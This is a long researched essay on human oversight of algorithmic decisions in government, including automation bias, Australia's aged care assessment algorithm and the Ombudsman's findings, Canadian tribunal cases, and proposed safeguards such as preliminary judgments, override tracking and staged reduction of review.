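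The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants, and the stereotype effect disappeared. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect this was because the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had just broken. The authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, so civil servants were probably more alert than usual. If so, officials can resist the effect, but they may not keep doing so once the scandal gets less attention.

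This selective acceptance is harder to spot than blanket deference, because the reviewer does sometimes disagree with the algorithm. An override rate of 20 per cent looks healthy, even if nearly all the overrides spare people who remind the reviewer of herself.

A legislature also cannot count on reviewers to notice that an algorithm discriminates. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with an AI system's advice. The professionals were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Their final decisions were less biased by gender when they used the fair system, so choosing a better algorithm reduced bias in a way that human oversight did not.

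### A score changes what people weigh

Even a careful reviewer who uses a score to improve her predictions may start making decisions differently in a way nobody intended. Ben Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen tested this in 2021 with 2,140 members of the public, who played either judges deciding on pretrial release or officials deciding on government loans.

The scores made people's estimates of risk more accurate. But in the loan experiment they also made people more cautious about any given level of risk, which reduced the aid granted by 8.3 per cent. In the bail experiment, participants reacted more sharply to increases in perceived risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9 per cent.

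A public loan scheme exists partly to help people whom a bank would turn away. The discretionary part of the decision is how much risk to accept for that purpose, and a default score doesn't measure that. Putting a precise number on one consideration, while the others remain impressions, seems to be enough to make an official give it more weight. She wouldn't notice the change, and an audit comparing her predictions with later outcomes would record an improvement.

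The participants were laypeople in a simulation, so the size of the effect may not carry over to loan officers who know what their scheme is for. But Green also cites simulated bail and sentencing decisions in which judges and law students gave risk more weight after seeing a score.

### Sixty files in a day

Suppose an official has to review 60 recommendations in a working day of 7.5 hours. She has 7.5 minutes for each file, half as long as the official with 30 files had. The doubled caseload is plausible, because managers who have just paid for an algorithm tend to expect more output. In those 7.5 minutes she has to open the file, read the recommendation, compare it with the evidence and record her decision.

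The average time per file understates the problem, because overriding a recommendation takes longer than agreeing with it. To override one, the official may have to telephone the applicant, write out her reasons and get a supervisor's approval. Suppose that takes 30 minutes. If she overrides 6 recommendations, she spends 180 minutes on them and has 5 minutes for each of the other 54 files. If she overrides 12, she spends 360 minutes on them and has less than two minutes for each of the other 48. Because each override leaves less time for the other applicants, a conscientious official will soon learn to override only flagrant errors.

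A fairly small amount of extra work can make people less likely to catch an AI system's mistakes. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck et al., 2025), 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions.

From 2014, an algorithm in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the category, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas and colleagues, 2015) reported that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Explanations included lack of time and fear of what supervisors would say. Some clerks may have checked the category and agreed with it, but an algorithm working from a short questionnaire would have to be remarkably good to deserve agreement in 99 cases out of 100. Poland abandoned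 the system in 2019.

### Who gets the blame for an override?

The Polish clerks' fear was reasonable. When an official's decision turns out badly, the mistake is hers alone if she overrode the algorithm, but if she followed it, the system her employer chose made the same mistake. The bail judges in Albright's study seem to have responded to this, since a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision easier to defend.

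*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) measured how the blame shifts by asking 1,334 American adults to imagine a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed something on a scan. When the radiologist missed a brain bleed without using AI, 56 per cent sided with the patient. That share was 50 per cent when an AI system had also missed the bleed and 73 per cent when the system had found it. The pattern was similar for a missed lung cancer.

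A mistake was therefore much worse for the radiologist if the machine had been right than if it had made the same mistake. The experiment didn't include a case where the radiologist correctly disagreed with the machine, presumably because no one sues over a correct diagnosis. Similarly, when an official overrides an algorithm, her good decisions mostly go unnoticed, while a bad one is recorded under her name.

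An employer can add to the pressure by monitoring overrides but not agreements, as the Australian government planned to do in aged care.

### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

About 1.1 million older Australians receive aged care services at home. Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has determined how much support each new applicant can get. An assessor interviews the person and fills in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire that draws on up to eleven clinical tests. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), released under freedom of information law, the algorithm considers what the person can do, how well existing help meets their needs, and any "compounding factors" that make the case more complex than similar ones. An official called an assessment delegate then issues the decision.

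The main programme has eight funding levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. An error of one level can change a person's funding by about A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. For someone who needs help to wash and eat, that may determine whether they can live at home.

#### How the override disappeared

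The department trialled the questions in 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. It then hired the consultants Taylor Fry to review whether the data were fit for building a system that would work alongside human funding assessments. Their review did not cover whether the system could do without a human decision-maker. They thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before it affected anyone's funding.

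According to HelloCare (2026), assessors had heard that they would be able to apply clinical judgement to the results. But the department said in talking points written for the eve of the launch that assessors must accept the level the algorithm produced for ongoing home support. They could still override it to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care. There was no exception for First Nations people.

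The override function stayed in the software, and anyone who used it had to give a reason. The department planned to monitor overrides regularly and to raise improper ones with the assessors' employers through its contracts with them, although it promised to be "supportive and educational" while people adjusted. In case anyone asked how the algorithm could be trusted once assessors lost their clinical judgement, the department's staff prepared the answer that the algorithm drew on more than 22,000 assessments, that assessors still used clinical judgement when they filled in the tool, and that the department would keep checking the results.

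The department took the legal position that the Aged Care Rules fix the criteria for each level and leave no room for a different level. If that is right, the final step is rule-bound and passes at least part of McCann's test. But the rules set out only the first two layers of the algorithm. According to an internal email, they don't contain the regression equations for the compounding factors, although independent experts could examine the equations. An older person therefore couldn't work out her level from the law alone.

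#### Complaints and 834 reviews

iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that many people who asked to be reassessed because their health had worsened were given a lower level of support. Scarr, in *Senate Speech*, raised the case of someone with motor neurone disease seeking more help. The industry body Ageing Australia collected over 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Lynda Henderson, who had helped design the tool, felt "fury" at what it had become.

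A Senate inquiry heard that the department had received 834 requests for internal review since November. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, so if it has kept up a roughly similar pace, about 1 per cent of people or fewer have asked for a review. This low rate is weak evidence that the assessments are right, because people have 28 days to ask, many are frail, and they often don't know how the algorithm reached its result. But the 834 requests don't show that the tool is wrong in most cases.

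#### Parliament and the Ombudsman

In mid-April 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an investigation into automated aged care assessments. The Australian Human Rights Commission welcomed the investigation (*Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026). The government then made a small change that let delegates return an assessment to the assessor if they found an error.

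Opposition parties wanted more, and on 2 July the Senate passed a bill requiring the tool to "support, not replace" an assessor's professional judgement. Only the governing Labor Party voted against it. The bill would let a qualified assessor overturn a result that had understated someone's needs or priority. The same morning, the aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised instead to let delegates refer difficult cases to the head of the department, who could then exercise discretion. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that Rae expected this to affect only a small number of people.

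Rae had said that the Senate's bill would cost A$6 billion to A$11 billion and lengthen waiting times to around five months, figures that Egan calls unsubstantiated. But he had a point about money, because overrides that can only raise a person's level will increase spending. If the budget is fixed, someone with a persuasive assessor may get help that would otherwise have gone to someone in the queue. The department's wish for consistency therefore deserves some weight, but it is a much better argument for limiting overrides than for banning them, because a ban keeps spending down partly by leaving known mistakes uncorrected.

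In August the Senate also backed a motion to abolish the tool, according to Aged Care Insite, though the motion doesn't bind the government.

In his report of 26 October, the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and that the law gave assessors no authority to replace a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that he thought the department had set up a legal framework without understanding important parts of it, and perhaps still didn't understand them. The trials and consultations that the department cited had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The department had also failed to check that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care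 algorithm unfair*. Those checks matter because how well an override works depends on the assessor who uses it.

EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) points out that the Ombudsman didn't test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or estimate how often they were wrong. So nobody has shown that assessors would make fewer mistakes overall, and the evidence on overrides suggests they could make more mistakes if they changed results on a hunch. But an assessor who has sat with someone and watched her try to stand up has the kind of information that helped the Allegheny hotline workers, and some of it won't fit into the questionnaire.

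#### Where things stand

The tool remains compulsory. The Senate's bill had not passed the House of Representatives when iTnews wrote about it in July. In late October the Ombudsman was still recommending a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision, and the department only "noted" that recommendation. The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman couldn't yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce the algorithm's results.

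The government expects people to be able to seek a review in exceptional circumstances from January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithm should report in the first half of that year. The independent MP Kate Chaney has introduced a bill that would require human oversight of high-risk automated decisions across the federal government, and a power to override them. She objects in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* that the government's remedy covers only aged care, and only results that are "clearly incorrect".

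### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, even if that person had little control over what the system did.

Green describes a case in Detroit where police arrested a Black man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the officers for how they had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer, although the chief had himself said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

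The detective deserved some of the blame, because a match from such an unreliable system is barely a lead and he could have investigated properly. But he hadn't decided to buy the system or to keep using it in a city with a large Black population despite its known weakness with Black faces. The people who made those decisions could blame him instead.

An Australian aged-care assessor has even less control than the detective. She can't change the level the algorithm assigns, though she is the person the family met and will probably hear from them if it is too low. The procedures also put her work under suspicion. Under the change that preceded the Senate vote, a delegate who sees an error sends the assessment back to the assessor. If the rules allow no level other than the algorithm's, a reviewer would presumably also have to find fault with her answers to change it.

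This also gives the assessor a reason to work backwards from the result she wants. If she thinks someone needs level 5, she could describe that person's worst days instead of the average ones until the algorithm assigns that level. Some assessors have probably done this. It restores some discretion, but in a form nobody can see or review, and it makes the algorithm's data less reliable.

### Reviewers who do have influence

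Still, a human in the loop sometimes exercises independent judgment. The Dutch civil servants showed no special deference to the algorithm, and the Allegheny hotline workers noticed trouble that was not reflected in a faulty score.

Some researchers worry that reviewers have too much influence. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, describe a senior decision-maker who chooses an algorithm to serve a public goal, such as reducing unemployment, and front-line reviewers who can change its recommendations. If the reviewers may change any recommendation, the senior decision-maker has no control over the result. Tschiatschek and colleagues also prove that even when reviewers may change only a small fraction of recommendations, a senior decision-maker who ignores their behaviour can choose the wrong algorithm.

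Suppose an algorithm picks 100 of 1,000 job seekers for a training course, and advisers may change up to 5 per cent of its 1,000 recommendations. With those 50 changes, they can remove 25 people from the course and add 25 others. Advisers can therefore agree with the algorithm on 95 per cent of job seekers and still decide who gets a quarter of the places.

Tschiatschek and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a standard dataset rather than in a job centre, so they showed what reviewers could do, not what reviewers usually do. But a reviewer who rarely overrides the algorithm may matter a great deal to the people whose cases she changes.

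### A decision or a signature?

Override rates are therefore a poor way to tell whether an official made a decision or just signed off on a recommendation. Some official guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. Frequent agreement is a reasonable cause for suspicion, but an official could avoid that suspicion by overriding one recommendation in ten at random. The employee at McCann's animal shelter changed nothing and still made a decision, because she would have acted on anything in the form that contradicted the recommendation.

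To judge whether an official still has discretion, we should ask whether something in the file could have led her to decide otherwise. For that, she must have looked at the evidence as well as the algorithm's recommendation, preferably the evidence first. Green cites experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm after making a preliminary decision of their own. It helps if she can learn something from information that the algorithm wasn't given. She also needs the power to act on what she finds, without having to spend half an hour or risk her job each time.

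The hotline workers came reasonably close to this. The Polish clerks had the power but little time and some reason to be afraid to use it. Australia's assessors have the evidence and have met the applicant, but they have no power to change the level. The minister's plan would give that power to the head of the department, who will usually know the applicant only from the file a delegate sends.

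## How can an organisation keep discretion and accountability around an algorithm?

Letting Australia's aged-care assessors change a result would require reorganising the work around the algorithm, not just improving the algorithm. McCann proposes the same remedy wherever a decision calls for discretion.

### Five choices around one algorithm

McCann finds sites of discretion in adopting an algorithm at all, selecting one, designing it, shaping the information that goes into it, and acting on what comes out. The person affected normally encounters only the last of these. McCann names the choices but doesn't set out the paperwork. For a city that wanted a program to score calls about aggressive dogs, it might look like this:

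| Choice | Who decides | What they should record | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting | The council or a head of department | The legal authority, the problem to solve and the alternatives | Voters, and a court if the statute doesn't allow it |
| Selecting | Purchasing staff, with animal control officers | How each product performed on local cases | Losing bidders, and residents if the city consults them |
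| Designing | Usually the supplier's engineers | What the score predicts, the training data, the cut-off and who approved each | Auditors and outside experts, if the contract gives them access |
| Shaping inputs | Call-takers and officers | What the caller said, including anything the form has no field for | The dog's owner, if he can see the record and correct it |
| Acting on the output | The officer | Her reasons, and any facts against the recommendation | The owner, by appealing to someone who can change the result |

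The inputs are easy to overlook. A call-taker who types "lunged at jogger" instead of "barked behind gate" may determine the score before any officer looks at the case.

Filling in such a table can also reveal a job that nobody is doing. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) distinguishes responsibility for performing a task from accountability for making sure that someone performs it well. Managers can delegate responsibility but usually not accountability. Adensamer and colleagues worry about "responsibility vacuums" inside organisations. With the Vienna Chamber of Labour, they developed Vera, a prototype tool that helps employers and works councils find them. In the dog program, the cut-off score could easily be nobody's responsibility if the officers assume the supplier had a good reason for it and the supplier assumes the city checked it.

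### Buying software, buying policy

Public agencies often buy algorithms instead of writing them, so the supplier's engineers decide what the system should predict, which data it learns from, which errors it should avoid most and how staff will see the results. In *Procurement as Policy*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue that agencies are therefore making policy through purchasing, without the procedures that policy normally requires. American purchasing rules mainly concern price, competition and fairness to bidders. They generally let only a supplier that lost out challenge a contract, so a family harmed by the software can't use them to contest its purchase.

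Mulligan and Bamberger's main example is COMPAS, the program that scored Eric Loomis. Wisconsin's courts may not use gender as a factor in sentencing. The state explained that COMPAS gave men and women the same assessment but compared each offender with a reference group of the same gender, so a man and a woman with identical answers could get different ratings. There may be a good statistical reason for this, but they found no evidence that the state had deliberated about it. When Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case, the federal government's lawyer conceded that the use of gender raised a serious constitutional question. He argued that the case was unsuitable for answering it, because it was unclear how COMPAS took gender into account.

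Other agencies knew just as little about what they had bought. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who requested records about six algorithmic programs from 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County supplied its algorithm and a substantial account of how it was developed. Most agencies had no record of what problem the model was meant to solve or how they would measure its success. Some of the best research on overrides also comes from Allegheny County, probably because researchers can study only what an agency lets them see.

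Mulligan and Bamberger say agencies should treat a design choice as policy when it limits the agency's later discretion or settles a conflict between values. Officials would then need to get expert advice, give reasons and involve the public. Mulligan and Bamberger also recommend "contestable design", meaning software that shows people the values built into it and prompts them to question those values. For the dog program, a screen could show how many more households officers would visit if the city lowered the cut-off, and the council itself could choose the cut-off.

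This advice is harder to follow with language models. A city that rents a general-purpose model has no say over its training data, and the supplier may replace the model halfway through the contract. The city then sets policy mostly through the instructions it writes for the model. It can publish those instructions and rerun a fixed set of old cases whenever the supplier changes something. Some systems may not get even this much scrutiny. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government* asks how local governments can review AI proposals that bypass the usual tender, and who in a local government has the capacity and leverage to manage the risks.

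### A tool that staff can refuse

McCann wants officials to think of an algorithm as a tool, and above all as one they can stop using. Staff should be able to reject any of its suggestions. The people who manage the system should be able to change how it deals with the public, retrain it on better data, make it use more of the file or abandon it.

Of its powers over an algorithm, an agency is most likely to lose the power to stop using it. After five years, the staff who could do the job without it may have left. Schmitz and Bryson add that a government which depends on one supplier is in trouble if that supplier goes bankrupt, loses interest or decides to exploit its position. If staff decided a small share of cases without the algorithm, they would keep the skill, and the agency could compare their decisions with the algorithm's.

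McCann's next requirement is "meta-expertise", an official's continuing awareness of her place in the system that produces a decision. Besides knowing about dogs, an officer needs to know what the program did to the file before she opened it, what pushes her towards its answer and what happens after she signs. Officials learn this partly from training and manuals, and partly from what managers say in the corridor. Meta-expertise matters legally in Canada, where courts defer to officials partly because they presume that officials have expertise. McCann warns that this presumption will hold only if officials remain central to decisions.

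He also warns agencies against setting throughput targets that staff can meet only with the algorithm's help. Under such targets, officials may decide against their own opinions or, more likely, never form an opinion at all.

#### Consistency without pressure

McCann bases this warning on Canadian cases about tribunals that tried to keep their members consistent. In *Consolidated-Bathurst*, a company objected because a panel of Ontario's labour relations board had discussed its case at a meeting of the full board, which included members who hadn't heard the evidence. The Supreme Court of Canada dismissed the company's appeal in March 1990, with two judges dissenting. According to the extract in Open Casebook's *Procedural Fairness*, the Court found the risk of such meetings fettering the panel's independence too small to create a reasonable apprehension of bias.

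In *Social Affairs Commission v. Noémie Tremblay* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada took a different view of a Quebec benefits tribunal. McCann quotes the Court's finding that the commission's system of referring cases to plenary meetings went against the legislature's intent, because the system was meant to produce "a prior consensus by persons not responsible for deciding the case". Under the two rulings, a tribunal may offer its members consultation but may not impose it.

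A model trained on past decisions combines the views of people who never met the applicant, so its recommendation resembles that prior consensus. McCann concludes that an agency shouldn't make such a tool compulsory for discretionary decisions unless the legislature has directed it to. The agency should also ask whether staff feel free to refuse the tool, even if the manual allows it.

The cases might even support a stricter rule. Colleagues at a full-board meeting may discuss only law and policy, but a program's rating of a dog as dangerous is a judgment about the facts. But the cases involved tribunals that held hearings, whereas a front-line official may take factual information from many sources as long as she still makes the decision. A reasonable compromise would be to show the owner the score and let him respond to it.

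Pressure on a decision-maker is hard to prove. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ellis-Don Ltd. v. Labour Relations Board (Ont.) et al* (2001), a panel changed its decision after the full board discussed a draft. The Court let the decision stand because the change concerned law and policy, and there was only speculation that anyone had tampered with the decision. Software could provide better evidence by logging an official's view before and after she sees an algorithm's recommendation.

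But such a log might put pressure on officials. Canadian tribunals are not allowed to take attendance or minutes at full-board meetings, presumably so that members don't feel watched. A record of how often each official disagrees with the algorithm gives a manager more power than an attendance list would. The agency could reduce the pressure by giving individual records to an independent auditor and showing managers only the totals.

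### Finding a home for a dog

In McCann's example of a well-used tool, an employee of British Columbia's animal welfare society checks a program's recommendation against the adoption form before she follows it. The form asks about the applicant's home, his previous pets and how he would care for the dog. The example is hypothetical, as the society doesn't use such a program.

Suppose an applicant's last dog died at two, and he explains in the comments that it had an inherited heart condition. The program recommends rejection and highlights the dog's age. The employee reads the comment, concludes that he was unlucky rather than careless, and approves him. She has clearly exercised discretion. Now suppose the society makes a series of changes to save time.

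It starts by replacing the form on the employee's screen with a summary that gives the dog's age at death but omits the comment. She has as much authority as before, but she no longer knows of any reason to use it. The harm is small if she can open the original with one click and sometimes does.

Her manager then sets a target of 60 applications an hour, which leaves her one minute for each. In that time she can do little but agree with the program, even though nobody has told her to.

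The society soon starts requiring a supervisor's signature whenever an employee departs from a recommendation, but not when she follows one. If she happens to see the comment about the heart condition, she now has to decide whether getting a signature for this applicant justifies delaying the rest of her queue.

The manager then tells staff to follow every recommendation unless the program has made a factual error. The dog did die at two, so there is no error to correct. The society has now fettered the employee's discretion, because a good reason for approving the applicant can no longer change the result.

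In the last change, the system emails each rejection after an hour unless somebody stops it. The applicant now gets an automated decision, even though an employee is still at the desk.

The society never changed the program, so an audit of the software's accuracy would have missed all of this. Until the final change, the society could truthfully claim that an employee approved every decision. A court would probably date the loss of discretion to the manager's instruction. The applicant had lost most of the benefit of discretion by the time nobody could read his comment.

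### Where the responsibility goes

These changes also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. The employee can blame the target, the manager can say the employee was at first free to disagree, and both can blame the program. Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for a structure in which responsibility dissipates, especially because people mistakenly treat a machine as a moral agent. They argue that an AI system can't bear responsibility because accountability depends on a lasting aversion to penalties, and an operator can remove a system's response to a penalty, or its memory of one, almost instantly.

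They argue that ethics sinks come from how people design the software and the institution around it, so AI does not make them inevitable and people can design them out. The case of the adoption office supports this, since every harmful change there was a management decision.

One of the three requirements in their framework is clear and just lines of human accountability for every decision that AI affects. Just accountability rules out moral crumple zones, because a person should answer for a result only if she had both discretion over the decision and a stake in the result. By this standard, the adoption employee shouldn't take the blame for decisions made after her manager's instruction.

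People must also be able to verify that the system works correctly for its purpose, though they don't have to understand its internal workings. For example, if a program marks the points on which two documents disagree, an official can read both documents and check. Schmitz and Bryson think this kind of checking will remain feasible as long as people can read both the laws that bureaucracies start from and the results they produce.

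Checking an algorithm's work on discretionary decisions seems to take almost as much effort as doing the work without it. To check whether a summary omits something important, an official must read the whole file, which is the work the summary was meant to save her. To check whether requiring a muzzle was the right choice, she more or less has to make the decision again. An agency can do this for a sample of cases, but if it did so for every case, it would hardly need the program.

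Finally, an agency should introduce AI only where it won't damage either of a bureaucracy's two purposes: carrying out the law legitimately and providing long-term stability. Schmitz and Bryson think most public bodies are inefficient enough that AI could improve one without harming the other. But they also suggest testing whether a malicious new government could quickly turn a system against the public, a sensible check that a purchasing department focused on price is unlikely to consider.

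### Answering for a case one never saw

Under the Australian Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note*, last updated in March 2026, any law that authorises automated decisions must nominate a natural person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility for them. The law typically treats the program's decisions as that person's own. The nominee is usually a minister or the head of an agency, but the note also permits nominating the agency itself if it is a separate legal entity. The note is a starting point for agencies, not official policy.

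Naming someone as responsible for an automated decision lets an applicant know whose decision to challenge, and it stops a department from telling a court that nobody decided. There is a precedent for this, since ministers have always answered for decisions they never saw. But in those cases some official had read the file and could explain the decision, and there may be no such official when the decision is automated.

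Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, divide accountability into responsibility, answerability and exposure to sanctions. Suppose a participant asks the head of Australia's disability insurance agency why a program rejected her claim. The head is responsible for authorising the program and could lose the job over it, but never saw the claim and can only have someone look up which rule the program applied. That is a complete answer if a rule settled the matter, but not if the claim called for judgement, because nobody exercised any.

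Holding only the front-line official accountable would be no better. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a public employee who ranks job applicants with software unsuited to the post. She is poorly trained and short of time, and her managers encourage her to use the software. She can truthfully say that relying on it seemed the best she could do. An applicant could reasonably find this answer unsatisfactory, but under this arrangement the managers who put her in that position don't owe him an explanation.

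Naming a senior person therefore provides accountability for the system, but not for individual decisions. An agency also needs someone who will review the evidence in a person's case on request and change the result if necessary. It should also record who approved the system by name, not just by job title. Otherwise an official could approve a bad program, retire and leave a successor to answer for it.

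### Testing the people as well as the program

Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in a written report, with evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public or a democratically accountable body would have to approve the report before the agency could use the algorithm.

Green would rule out some uses from the start, including police facial recognition. For others, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An algorithm is trustworthy in this sense if it has passed rigorous tests on the task in question, the tests were strict enough for the stakes, and outsiders can inspect its code and data.

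| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with an algorithm where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with an algorithm where rigorous research shows a benefit |

Green proposes gathering this evidence through experiments, first with members of the public, who are quick to recruit, and then with the officials who would use the tool. Monitoring would continue after the tool is launched.

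These experiments needn't be very large. Suppose animal control officers catch half of a program's wrong recommendations, and the city wants to know whether a redesigned screen would raise that to 70 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of wrong recommendations it needs under each design is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 90.

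Vancouver's ten officers would each have to judge nine wrong recommendations per design, mixed in with correct ones. The city would need more if the officers differed greatly from one another. It should also run the test at the pace it expects in practice, because officers with a free afternoon may catch mistakes they would miss with sixty files to get through.

For the approval stage, Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a 2018 ordinance requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use. The city council decides whether to allow the technology after discussing it at a public meeting. American state and federal agencies could use their existing procedure for new regulations, which requires them to publish a proposal and respond to comments.

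Green's proposal works better for predictions than for choices, because he would mostly judge improvement by accuracy and fairness, and a choice between requiring a muzzle and requiring a short leash has no correct answer to score it against. The city could instead plant a relevant fact in a test file and check whether officers notice it and give it weight.

The proposal also puts the whole burden of proof on the algorithm. The bail judges who mostly did worse than a risk score did not have to pass an experimental test before they could detain anyone. Green replies that rejecting an algorithm doesn't have to mean keeping the existing process, but in a busy court it often will. A fairer rule would also test the existing process on the same cases.

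### Do the everyday measures work?

Less ambitious safeguards are easier to adopt, but most have had surprisingly little testing. Much of the evidence predates 2022 and comes from laboratories.

#### Forming a view first

The most promising measure is to make officials record a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. This helped people in the experiments that Green cites. It would also improve the process in McCann's adoption example, where the employee sees the recommendation first and then reads the form with it in mind.

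The main drawback of asking officials for a first opinion is the time it takes. If each opinion takes three minutes, an agency that makes 50,000 decisions a year needs another 2,500 hours, or roughly a year and a half of one official's work. Asking in a random fifth of cases would take only 500 hours. It is unclear whether officials would still form an honest view after a year of this, or just type something to make the recommendation appear.

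#### Sending unusual cases to people

Finnish agencies and German tax offices send cases that don't fit the automatic procedure to officials. This is sensible, but there is little evidence on how well such systems detect unusual cases. The cases they miss are also the hardest to find afterwards.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 applications have some unusual feature that matters. The system sends 1,000 applications to officials, including 70 of those 100. The other 30 are among the 9,000 it does not send. If auditors check 200 of those 9,000 at random, they should expect to find fewer than one of the 30 (200 × 30 / 9,000 ≈ 0.7). Random checks can therefore show whether a system is missing large numbers of unusual cases, but they will help very few applicants. Letting people flag their own cases, as German taxpayers can, would probably help more.

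#### Tracking overrides

Green recommends tracking overrides to see, for example, whether officials make exceptions more often for people of one race. This is worth doing, even though the override rate alone is a poor sign of whether officials are thinking.

Some agencies go further and require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for each override. Green lists this among the measures that researchers have yet to evaluate. The requirement might well have stopped some of the careless overrides in the bail court. But it also discourages good overrides, as in the adoption office, because officials can avoid the extra work by agreeing with the algorithm. An agency could reduce this difference in effort by also asking for reasons in a random tenth of the cases where officials agreed.

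#### Giving reasons

Earlier experiments found that explaining an algorithm's output to an official can make her trust it more than she should. The reasons she gives to an applicant are more valuable, provided they are her own. In *Khan*, a 1992 case about a disciplinary committee for doctors, Ontario's Court of Appeal accepted that a lawyer could help the committee draft its reasons. According to the extract in Open Casebook, the aim was to produce reasons that fully and accurately reflected the committee's thinking.

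By that standard, a language model may edit an official's reasons but not supply them. But the letter looks equally good either way. The official could write two lines in her own words before the model drafts anything, and the agency could keep those lines with a time stamp. This would take little effort, but there is no evidence yet on whether it improves decisions.

#### Appealing to a person

An appeal is worthwhile only if the person who hears it looks at the original evidence and can change the result. When a law treats a computer program's decisions as the agency head's own, the head may be unable to review them. OPC tells agencies to resolve this problem when they draft the law.

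There is no good estimate of how many automated mistakes are corrected on appeal. Counting appeals doesn't give one, because the people worst affected may be the least able to appeal. The agency also has to fix the program when an appeal reveals a fault in it, which Robodebt's managers failed to do.

### Loosening oversight in stages

An agency could also start with complete human review and then reduce it. Suppose a health authority lets an AI system prescribe acne creams from a short list without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. She reviews decisions after the fact for the next 400, then checks only a weekly sample.

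The system therefore begins as decision support and becomes automated decision-making after 100 patients. If it made a serious mistake with one patient in 100, there would be a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through the first 100 without one. If there are no serious mistakes in the first 100 patients, that rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only error rates above about 3 per cent. After 500 patients without one, the limit falls to about 0.6 per cent.

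These figures are accurate only if the physician notices every mistake. Automation bias makes that doubtful if she sees the system's choice before forming her own view. The approval stage would therefore provide better evidence if she recorded her own prescription first.

The weekly sample may be slow to reveal a decline in accuracy. If a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and the error rate rises to 3 per cent, she would find no errors in about 54 per cent of weeks (0.97²⁰).

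Acne would be a good condition to try this on, because the short list limits the possible harm and a patient who reacts badly to a cream can usually stop using it. But patient 101 gets a prescription that no physician has approved, and skipping that approval would be much harder to justify for a decision to deport someone or take away a child. An agency that reduces oversight in this way should base each reduction on results as well as the number of cases. It should also decide in advance how many errors would bring back full review, and return to the first stage whenever the supplier replaces the model.
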